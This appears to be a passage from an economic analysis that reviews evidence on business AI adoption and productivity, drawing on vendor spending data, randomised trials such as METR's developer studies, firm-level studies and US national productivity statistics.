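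The index misses free tools, employees' personal accounts and AI that comes with other software, such as Gemini in Google's office package. If Marlow Mutual cancelled its chatbot subscriptions because its email provider had added an equally good assistant at no extra charge, it would stop counting as an adopter even though it used AI as much as before.

Those omissions make the figures too low, but Ramp's customer base probably makes them too high as national estimates. In March 2026, for example, 80% of the venture-backed businesses on Ramp paid for AI (Ramp, *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up*, 2026). Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that its customers were more likely to adopt AI, but replied that leaving out free tools has the opposite effect. The two errors cancel out only if they are about the same size.

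A bank's records suggest that Ramp's customers are not typical. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) covers 4.6 million small firms with Chase accounts, of which about 12% paid for generative AI in 2025. Ramp's figure for small businesses was 50% in September 2026. Some of the gap comes from the later date and from the Chase customers that have no employees. But JPMorganChase counted payments over a whole year and Ramp over a single month, which should have narrowed the gap. Ramp's overall rate is also more than twice the Census Bureau's. Ramp's index is better evidence of how adoption is changing than of its national level, and even the changes need some caution because the sample grew from about 30,000 firms in early 2025 to more than 85,000.

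The bank's records also cover new firms. Among firms that first appeared in 2019, it took 77 months for 10% to have paid for an AI service, compared with six months for those that first appeared in 2025. JPMorganChase describes this as reaching 10% almost 13 times faster, but most of the difference comes from the firms' different starting dates. If each group is dated from the middle of its starting year, every group from 2019 to 2025 reached 10% in the second half of 2025. Old and new firms were evidently responding to the same products at the same time. New firms do seem somewhat quicker to adopt AI, since 6.5% of the 2025 group paid for it in their first month.

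### The pause of November 2025

| Month | Share of Ramp's business customers paying for AI |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 35% |
| May 2025 | 41% |
| October 2025 | 44.8% |
| November 2025 | 45% |
| December 2025 | 46.6% |
| March 2026 | 50.4% |
| September 2026 | 55.9% |
| October 2026 | 56.8% |

Journalists saw a possible plateau twice in 2025. The first was in June, when *Corporate AI adoption may be leveling off, according to Ramp data* (2025) and Mousicos (2025), in *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off*, reported a flat reading for May after about ten months of growth.

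The second time, Ramp's own headlines changed direction within three weeks. *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), published on 19 November, reported a rise of 0.9 points in October. *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025), published on 10 December, reported a rise of about 0.2 points in November. Trade-press headlines followed, such as The Stack's *AI adoption is now flat across US businesses, index finds*. In a sample of 50,000 firms, the difference between the two rises is about 350 firms, few enough for the timing of invoices to matter.

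Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, declined to call it a turning point. He thought the boost from the year's new models had faded. He expected growth to resume if models improved again or if early adopters worked out the best uses and others copied them. He also noted that adoption was still rising in retail, construction and manufacturing, where it had been low.

Growth resumed the following month. The index rose by about 1.4 points a month between November and March, up from about 0.7 between May and November. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, in late November, and Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) shows the share of businesses paying Anthropic rising from 24.4% to 30.6% in March alone. That fits Kharazian's first explanation but doesn't prove it. Four months of further growth showed that 45% was not the ceiling of the S-curve. If adoption stayed flat in most sectors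 for several months, even after the release of a clearly better model, that would be much stronger evidence of a ceiling.

Ramp overstated AI adoption in mid-2026, when it wrote in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". Its own index had only recently passed 50%. The index rose by 12.1 points in the year to September 2026, and at that pace it would not reach 100% until 2030.

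### Spending per employee

Ramp's figures on how much firms spend on AI are more striking than its adoption rate. In September 2026, the median firm paying for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month. Among the top 1% of paying firms, the median was $9,568, about 600 times as much. If Marlow had 600 staff, it would spend about $9,400 a month at the overall median rate and $5.7 million a month at the top 1% rate.

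The higher figure, $9,568 per employee, covers more than employees' own requests. TechInformed reports that Ramp also counts rented computing power and payments for models that firms build into their own software. A start-up with ten staff and a popular AI app pays for all its users' requests, so dividing its bill by ten greatly overstates how much the staff themselves use AI.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) estimates that the top 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic, and describes them as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support had reached 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June, which may be an early sign of heavy use spreading beyond software. But because spending is so concentrated,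 a few large customers could have caused that increase.

Between mid-2026 and October, spending at the median firm rose from $11.38 to $16.32, and the figure for the top 1% rose from $7,449 to about $10,200. Kharazian calls growth at the median firm "relatively sluggish", but both increases are roughly 40%.

Spending can also understate growth in use because prices are falling. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Among customers whose tokens Ramp tracks, weekly token use rose 37% over the four weeks to 23 October, while weekly spending on tokens rose only 9%.

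Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for AI agents working without people by measuring Sunday's share of business token use. Agents that ran evenly through the week would use a seventh of their tokens, or 14.3%, on Sundays. Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

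That is probably right, but autonomous agents could account for more of the usage than the title suggests. If people used no AI on Sundays, agents running evenly all week could account for 44% of tokens. An agent that answers customers' questions would also be busiest on the days when customers get in touch.

### How Anthropic classifies conversations

Payment records contain little information about what people do with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, is based on their requests. For the chat product, Anthropic has typically sampled about a million conversations per report and used Claude to sort them, so researchers see totals rather than individual transcripts. Claude matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government catalogue of what each occupation involves, and then to one of five ways of working with Claude.

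Two of the five count as automation: giving Claude a whole task with little discussion ("directive" use), and giving it a task and then feeding back corrections. The other three count as augmentation: asking for an explanation, developing a piece of work together, and asking Claude to check something. A Marlow handler is automating when she types "Write a letter declining this claim" and augmenting when she asks whether her own letter is clear.

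Anthropic classifies business traffic, the requests that firms' own software sends to Claude, in the same way. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that 77% of this traffic was automated in August 2025, compared with about half of chat conversations. The high share is partly inevitable, since when a program sends Claude 10,000 invoices overnight, nobody is there to discuss them. The report also suggests that complicated business uses depend on giving Claude the right background information, which some firms can do only after expensive work on their data.

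Directive use, a form of automation, rose to 39% of chats by August 2025 but fell back to 32% by November. Appel and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the August spike had overstated the speed of the change, though they still thought the long-term trend was towards automation. The measurements are also uncertain by a few percentage points. When they classified the August chats with two versions of Claude, they got automated shares of 49% and 45%.

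Anthropic (2026) reports that in February 2026, augmentation rose slightly again in chats and automation fell sharply in business traffic. But people were also moving coding work from the chat product to Claude Code, where they delegate more. In its June 2026 edition, Anthropic found that a typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in Claude's chat and Cowork products but one prompt in Claude Code. If the people who delegate most leave the chat product, the automated share of chats can fall while total delegation rises.

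### Concentration by task

A small number of tasks account for a large share of Claude's use. In November 2025 the ten most common tasks made up 24% of chats, including 6% for correcting software errors. The top ten's share of chats fell to 19% by February 2026, but in business traffic the share rose from 28% in August 2025 to 33% in February 2026.

The wider variety in chats is weak evidence that AI was spreading through businesses. Part of the change came from coding work moving elsewhere, part from students being on holiday, and part from new users asking about sport or home repairs. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of chats between November and February. Anthropic reports that for 49% of jobs, people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. That figure hardly changed over the same three months. It is based on a cumulative count of tasks that have appeared in the samples,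 so it is a poor guide to how many workers in those jobs use Claude.

### Differences between places

To compare places, Anthropic divides a country's or state's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means average use per working-age person. In August 2025 Israel scored 7, Singapore about 4.6 and Nigeria 0.2.

American states seemed to be converging quickly. Appel and colleagues modelled this with the equation

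Uₜ = Uₜ₋₁^β,

where U is a state's score and t counts periods of three months. The closer β is to zero, the faster every score moves towards 1. The change from August to November 2025 gave a β of about 0.77, so a state that started with a score of 2 would fall to 1.7 after three months and 1.3 after a year. A β of 0.99 would match the much slower spread of important twentieth-century technologies.

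Appel and colleagues estimated that use per person would even out across the states in two to five years, but warned that this was very uncertain because they had only three months of data. After the February sample, with three more months of data, Anthropic raised the estimate to five to nine years. Meanwhile, the gap between countries widened slightly, as the top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted use rose from 45% to 48%.

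### Do users get better with experience?

Anthropic found in the February data that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a higher share of successful conversations than newer users. The difference was about 5 percentage points, or 3 points among people doing the same narrow task. With further controls for the model, type of use and country, it was 4 points.

If this is learning, it helps explain why the benefits of AI arrive slowly, since each new group of users needs months of practice. But Anthropic points out that early users may always have been different, and that people who got poor results may have left. Suppose half of all new users succeed 60% of the time, the other half succeed 70% of the time, and nobody improves. If four out of five people in the weaker half then give up, the average success rate rises from 65% to 68.3%, which would account for most of the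 4-point difference without any learning. Following the same people from their first week would be a better test. Claude also judges whether each conversation succeeded, so one that ends with a confident wrong answer may count as a success.

### OpenAI's business customers

In OpenAI's records, the growth in use depends heavily on the measure chosen. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that weekly messages from ChatGPT Enterprise customers grew about eightfold in a year, but that the average worker sent only 30% more. Dividing 8 by 1.3 gives roughly a sixfold rise in the number of workers, so most of the growth came from new users rather than heavier use. The word "vague" in the title of heise online's *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies* seems fair for some of the other figures, such as a 320-fold rise in the average organisation's use of "reasoning"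 tokens, which OpenAI reports without giving the starting level.

OpenAI also compares "frontier firms", its heaviest users, with typical firms. In December 2025 it reported that firms at the 95th percentile sent twice as many messages per seat as the median firm. OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* kept the 95th percentile but counted tokens per worker, which gave a ratio of 3.5. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August 2026, used the top 10% of firms and counted only tokens generated by models. By that measure, the ratio rose from 2.6 in January to 8.3 in June.

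The three reports can't be combined into one trend, but the rise from 2.6 to 8.3 is large, and both figures use the same definition. Much of the rise probably reflects AI agents, which generate far more text than chatbots do. By June, Codex, OpenAI's agent, produced 64% of the tokens that OpenAI's business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT. Suppose staff at two firms chat with AI equally often, but 15% of the staff at one firm also run an agent that generates 50 times as many tokens as one person's chats. That firm generates 8.5 times as many tokens per user, although 85% of its staff use AI exactly as staff at the other firm do.

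OpenAI reports that the number of people using Codex each week grew 108-fold in legal work between February and the summer, compared with fivefold in engineering. Without the starting numbers, we can't rule out that legal users grew from only ten to about a thousand. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) found that six months after a firm adopted ChatGPT, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives, so executives who judge their firm's use of AI by their own habits may underestimate it.

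### Records kept by the sellers

Data from a single vendor can make a change in market share look like a change in AI use. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI fell by 2.9 percentage points, while the share paying Anthropic rose by 3.8. Someone who saw only OpenAI's customer data might have concluded that businesses were giving up on AI.

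All three companies also have a commercial interest in AI adoption. OpenAI's reports advise firms to use more agents, which OpenAI sells, and Ramp sells software for tracking spending on AI. This doesn't make their counts wrong, and both Ramp's Sunday figures and Anthropic's slower estimate for the states are unhelpful to anyone promoting a rapid transformation. But the companies' interests do affect which questions get answered. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of laboratories hold most of the data and that their published analyses often answer the laboratories' own questions. It has let three outside research groups design their own studies, and it collects the data for them.

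None of these records measures whether the work was worth doing. If one Marlow handler gets a usable letter from a single request and another needs ten attempts, the second looks like the more advanced user in the records. OpenAI itself calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value.

Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) shows that the quarter of businesses spending most on AI more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025, while businesses that spent nothing on AI grew by 15%. The two groups had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT, so the gap can't be explained by heavy spenders having always grown faster. But a firm whose sales took off in 2023 for some other reason would also have had more money to spend on AI. To find out what AI contributed, researchers need to compare similar workers or firms with and without it.

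## Experiments and before-and-after studies of firms

The cleanest comparison comes from a randomised trial, in which chance decides who may use AI. In an early trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a small web server as quickly as possible and let some of them use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. According to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's review of research up to March 2026, the programmers with Copilot finished 55.8% faster.

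The programmers were assigned to groups at random, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But the job was short and self-contained, and automatic tests showed the programmers whether their code worked. A trial like this shows what one tool did for certain people on a task the researchers chose. Marlow Mutual's programmers, who maintain an old claims system, might gain much less.

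### Who gains from AI

One of the best-known workplace studies, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, covered 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm. The firm introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The firm did not randomise the order in which agents got it. Imas reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced agents improved by 30 to 35%, while the most skilled gained very little and the quality of their work sometimes slipped.

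Nicholas Otis and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in a five-month randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some owners could consult an adviser built on GPT-4 through WhatsApp, and the rest got a standard business guide. The adviser had no statistically significant effect on average revenue or profit. Businesses that were doing well at the start did about 15% better with the adviser, while weaker ones did 8 to 10% worse. If the two groups were equally large, these effects would average about 3%, which is very hard to detect in the earnings of a few hundred small businesses.

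AI helped the weakest support agents but harmed the weakest business owners, possibly because their tasks differ. A support agent gets a question the customer has already put into words, and the AI assistant can draw on how good agents answered similar ones. A business owner has to decide what to ask the AI and which advice to ignore. Because of such differences, some firms would be right to wait even when a trial elsewhere has found a large gain.

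In a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those with GPT-4 worked 25% faster and produced better work on tasks the model could handle. On a task beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than colleagues without it, apparently because they trusted confident wrong answers.

Most of these trials measured a single task. A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening came closer to measuring final output. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan. The AI group required 44% fewer readings, and screening found 338 cancers in that group, compared with 262 in the standard group. Reading scans is the core of the service, so a gain on that task could easily reach patients. The trial shows that a hospital can benefit, but not how soon most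 hospitals will adopt the system.

### Developers who felt faster and were slower

Nearly 5,000 developers took part in three randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Those with an AI tool completed 26% more pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. But developers can raise this count without doing more work, by splitting one change in two. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR avoided this problem in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* by having developers list their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI.

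They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each one listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

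Becker and colleagues defined the effect as

(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

and adjusted it for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. The result was +19%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. The developers had forecast 76 minutes, and after the trial they still believed that it had been 80. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting 61 minutes and machine-learning researchers 62.

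The estimate is imprecise because the trial had only 16 developers. Its confidence interval runs from 2% slower to 39% slower, so the trial only just establishes that AI slowed them down. The evidence that they overestimated AI's effect on their speed is much stronger, because even a 2% slowdown is far below the 20% speed-up they reported.

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the time tasks actually took, so they could tell a long job from a short one. But they misjudged how the tool affected their speed. This is a serious problem for surveys that ask people how many hours AI saves, since the answer requires the same judgement.

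Screen recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Their projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, some of them unwritten, about which the models had far less information than the developers did. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could well save time.

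### How adoption destroys the control group

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals included slowdowns of up to 9%. When METR (2026) published these figures in February, it called them unreliable.

The main reason was that some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Developers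 who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts seven to 9.5 hours each and three to two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 72.5. If the developer withholds the three tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial can measure only the 5% saving on the other seven, not the 27.5% saving across all ten.

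METR's data contain a hint of this. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analyst writing as TFD (2026) estimates a 6% speed-up across all tasks and a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Since the gain was larger where developers expected more, it was probably larger still on the tasks they withheld. METR thinks its estimates are likely too low, but it has only very weak evidence about the size of the underestimate.

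A trial needs people who are willing to work without AI, and wide adoption makes them rare and unrepresentative. In many workplaces, it also makes it hard to keep the control group from using AI. Suppose AI raises a worker's output from 100 to 120, and half of the control group use it secretly. Average output in the control group is then 110, and the measured gain shrinks from 20% to 9%.

People's ability to work without AI may also change, which would bias the result the other way. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 engineers learn a new programming library with or without AI. In a later quiz, the AI group scored 50% and the others 67%, according to Imas. If programmers who learn with AI end up slower without it than programmers were in 2021, a trial that takes AI away from them will overstate how much work has sped up since then.

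### One task, two models

METR's latest design compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave each participant eight hours of active work to shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes an AI model. They randomly assigned participants to use Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer model, Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

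Participants couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI, because there was only one task. That task was unusually favourable to AI, since a computer can measure a script's running time exactly. The speed-up counts only hours of human work, not the cost of running the model. Most importantly, it measures the gain from replacing one AI model with another, so it can't be compared directly with the 19% slowdown of 2025. It is good evidence that newer models can speed up the same kind of worker considerably, at least on work like this.

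Even a perfect trial leaves open which tasks should count when measuring the gain from AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates the gain on the tasks people did before AI from the gain on the tasks they do now. Suppose a programmer at Marlow used to spend four hours a day on coding and four on meetings, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. The work that used to fill the eight-hour day now takes five hours, so the gain is 1.6-fold. But the programmer still codes for four hours a day and now produces what used to take 16. Including meetings, the programmer's current daily work would take 20 hours without AI, so the gain on that work is 2.5-fold.

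The gain in value should be between 1.6 and 2.5, because much of the extra code was not worth writing when coding took more work. This explains some of the gap between the speed-ups measured in trials and those people report. A founder who reports a tenfold speed-up may be right about a project that nobody would have attempted before AI.

### From written code to finished software

Researchers have to follow firms for longer than a trial lasts to find out whether faster work raises a firm's output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records cover 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and include code changes, project tickets and calendar entries.

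The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, which allows a before-and-after comparison with a control group. Suppose Marlow adopts a coding agent and its completed projects rise from 100 a year to 112, while a similar insurer without one goes from 100 to 107. The estimated effect is five projects, because Marlow would probably have completed seven of the twelve extra projects anyway. This method works only if both firms' output would have grown by the same amount without the agent. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which may be unrelated to a firm's growth. That is plausible, though a firm that approves software quickly may also be better run in other ways.

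Coding assistants, which suggest code, had small effects. Agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton found that resolved tickets and completed projects rose only slightly after firms adopted agents, and neither increase was statistically significant. The estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12%, but a useful gain, such as 8%, would still fit the data.

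The extra code got stuck in review, where another engineer checks a change before it becomes part of the product. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Chen and Stratton checked whether firms were taking on bigger tickets, which would hide a gain in output, and found no sign that they were.

The next table shows how this can happen, using an invented piece of software that takes 100 hours to deliver.

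| Stage | Before AI | Coding becomes twice as fast | Review also takes 50% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | 30 hours | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Coding | 30 hours | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| Review | 20 hours | 20 hours | 30 hours |
| Testing and release | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Total | 100 hours | 85 hours | 95 hours |

If coding takes a share f of delivery time and becomes s times as fast, the new delivery time is 1 − f + f/s of the old one. With f at 0.3 and s at 2, delivery time falls by 15%. Even instant coding would reduce it by no more than 30%. On a 100-hour project, doubling coding speed saves 15 hours, but two-thirds of that saving disappears if developers have more code to check and need to correct more of it, adding 10 hours of work.

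This assumes that staff can shift their hours freely between stages. If only certain people may review code, a queue forms instead. Suppose Marlow's reviewers can handle 50 changes a week and its programmers start submitting 60. Marlow still finishes 50, and the backlog grows by ten every week until it moves programmers into reviewing or lets AI do some of the reviews.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found the same narrowing among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier, because people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. Developers who had adopted autocomplete and both interactive and autonomous agents made 180% more commits (saved changes to code), but worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

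An increase of 180% is far above anything in Chen and Stratton's data. Much of the difference probably comes from who counts as an adopter. Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a firm, including engineers who never open the tool, while Demirer and colleagues follow individuals who chose it. Developers may also pick up a new tool just when a busy project begins, which would inflate the estimate, but Demirer and colleagues reduce this concern by matching people on recent activity and running the same test on coding tools without AI.

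Releases of new apps have risen in most of the four online stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or customers need time to find them.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how well extra code can make up for limited human effort at the next stage. Their answer is an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean not at all. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights for code X and human effort H, is

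Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where Y is output and the power of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Set X and H to 1, so that Y is also 1. If X doubles and H stays the same, output rises by about 21%. If X becomes unlimited, output still rises by only 26%. To get much further, AI has to help with the human stages too. The researchers expect it to do so as it improves, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

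### Pay and hours in Denmark

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted AI agents, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied a wider group of workers by linking surveys about AI to official Danish records for 25,000 people in 11 occupations that AI might affect. Imas reports that they found no effect on earnings, hours or wages two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change their hiring or total pay in any distinctive way either.

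At employers that provided a chatbot and training, 93% of these workers had used AI at work, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. If each worker in that 19% saved one hour of an eight-hour day, the total would be about 2.4% of all working time. Smaller savings by other workers would raise this figure, and including employers that provided no chatbot would lower it. So even if the reported savings were real and workers received all the benefit as pay, their pay might not rise by much more than 2%.

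Employers have little reason to pass on all the benefit so soon, so pay is a slow and indirect measure of productivity. Some of the saved time also went into new work. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on tasks they had not done before, such as checking AI output, and the share was 17% where employers actively promoted AI. The Danish results are strong evidence against a large early effect on pay and hours, but they don't rule out small gains in output.

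### Early losses in manufacturing

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that American manufacturers that adopted AI did worse at first. The study combined Census surveys covering 2017 and 2021 with performance data on firms and plants. The AI it covered included machine vision, for instance to spot defects, and software that predicts sales or when a machine will need maintenance, but not the kind of AI behind chatbots. About 23% of plants used some form of AI in 2021.

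A plant whose AI use was one standard deviation above the average had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. This may be because struggling plants were more likely to try AI. To account for that possibility, McElheran and colleagues used differences in adoption that came from whether a lack of AI skills had held a plant back, and estimated a productivity loss of about 44%. This estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on the availability of skills, and McElheran and colleagues don't regard it as typical. Because the estimate is so large, its direction is more credible than its size.

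These plants went through physical disruption as well as making the uncounted investment that the productivity J-curve describes. They held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning management routines that had worked well, such as regular reviews of targets and production problems. A plant can apparently damage a good system while trying to fit AI into it, and Marlow faces the same risk.

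Plants that adopted AI early later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. But these averages cover only businesses that survived. If 100 plants with equal output adopt AI, 15 close and the other 85 each grow by 10%, the survivors' average growth is 10% but the total output of the original 100 has fallen by 6.5%.

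McElheran and colleagues don't know the year in which each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022. The evidence therefore supports a dip followed by growth, but it isn't enough to estimate how long the dip lasts.

### Results for older tools

Researchers need time to collect and analyse data, and AI companies release new models while they do it.

| Study | AI covered | Latest data | Publication or current version |
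|---|---|---|---|
| McElheran and colleagues | Predictive AI in factories | 2022 | December 2025 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Chatbots | December 2024 | 2026 |
| Becker and colleagues | Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Chen and Stratton | Coding assistants and agents | March 2026 | August 2026 |

A quick trial like METR's can appear within weeks, but a study of what happens to a firm in the two years after it adopts a tool will always describe a tool that is at least two years old. The Danish results are therefore almost no evidence about the effects of agents, which few firms had in 2024. They are also no evidence that a boom is coming.

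Some findings go out of date faster than others. METR's estimate for experienced developers probably changed from a slowdown to a speed-up within a year. Bottlenecks seem to last longer, and Demirer and colleagues can show this because they used one method for several generations of tools. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%. With both kinds of agent added, the gains were 180% and 30%. Better tools therefore led to more finished software, but the gain in releases fell from a quarter of the gain in commits to a sixth. Predictions of business output based on the latest speed-up on a single task are likely to be too high and too early, unless AI also takes over the checking.

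That had not happened everywhere by late 2026. Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. The test covered one employer, but it used newer models than any of the trials did, and Epoch AI's staff would still have had to check and correct the results.

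## What economy-wide statistics show so far

Unlike trials and studies of a few hundred firms, national statistics count everyone's output, including that of firms that tried AI and gave up, so an economic takeoff would eventually have to appear in them. Most of the rise in growth would come from higher output per hour, since AI would be doing work that used to take people's time. The rise would probably appear first in the industries that use AI most.

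The table shows growth in US output per hour over several periods. The first three rows come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and exclude farms. The other three are San Francisco Fed figures for the business sector, reported in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026).

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
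| 1947 to late 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to late 2026 | 2.3% |
| 1996 to 2004 | 3.3% |
| 2005 to 2022 | 1.5% |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a long slow period to roughly its postwar average. It is still slower than in the computer boom around 2000, a period that hardly anyone would call a takeoff. At 2.3% a year, output per hour doubles in about 30 years, compared with 14 years at 5%.

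Nonfarm business productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026). On 8 December the Bureau raised this to 2.4%, with output up 2.6% and hours worked up 0.2%. In the third quarter alone, productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. But quarterly rates vary widely. The rate was only 0.3% two quarters earlier (Quartz, 2026), and the 2020 jump had nothing to do with AI.

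No takeoff has been observed so far. In November 2026 the chair of the Federal Reserve said that AI could lift US growth above its long-run average, but stressed that the central bank's scenarios were illustrations, not forecasts, according to EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026).

### Growth from building data centres

AI already adds to US growth through construction and equipment, which Carollo and colleagues examine in the Fed staff paper. Companies announced plans for more than $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper. In the paper's middle scenario, data-centre investment reaches an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027, over 2% of GDP.

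About half of the money goes on imports, mostly high-tech equipment. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $5 billion on imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $10 billion, but the national accounts subtract imports, so GDP rises by $5 billion. If the company spends the same amount the following year, GDP stays at the higher level but the spending adds nothing more to growth, because only an increase in spending does that.

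Goldman Sachs says AI's boost to the U.S. economy is close to its maximum (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*), and it could be right even if spending keeps setting records. Soto and colleagues estimated the contribution of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment after allowing for trade. The contribution was considerable from the start of 2025 to early 2026 but swung widely because imports surged in some quarters.

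This growth can happen without AI making anyone who uses it more productive. The build-out may even hold back other firms for a time, because higher equipment prices leave them less money for their own investment. Consumer prices for audio, video and computer equipment rose by almost 8% in the year to March 2026, after previously falling by about 3% a year. Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson warned in November that AI investment was adding to demand and inflation, while the timing and scale of the productivity gains remained uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026).

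### A pickup that began too early

In a paper published on 12 November 2026, Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far. They think its recent pickup is mostly due to factors that were already present before generative AI spread.

The timing supports those who doubt that AI caused the faster productivity growth. Productivity was already growing faster in 2023, when at most about one firm in twenty used AI. If those firms produced 10% of the country's output, they would have needed to become 10% more productive within a year to add one percentage point to national growth. No survey of executives has found a gain close to that.

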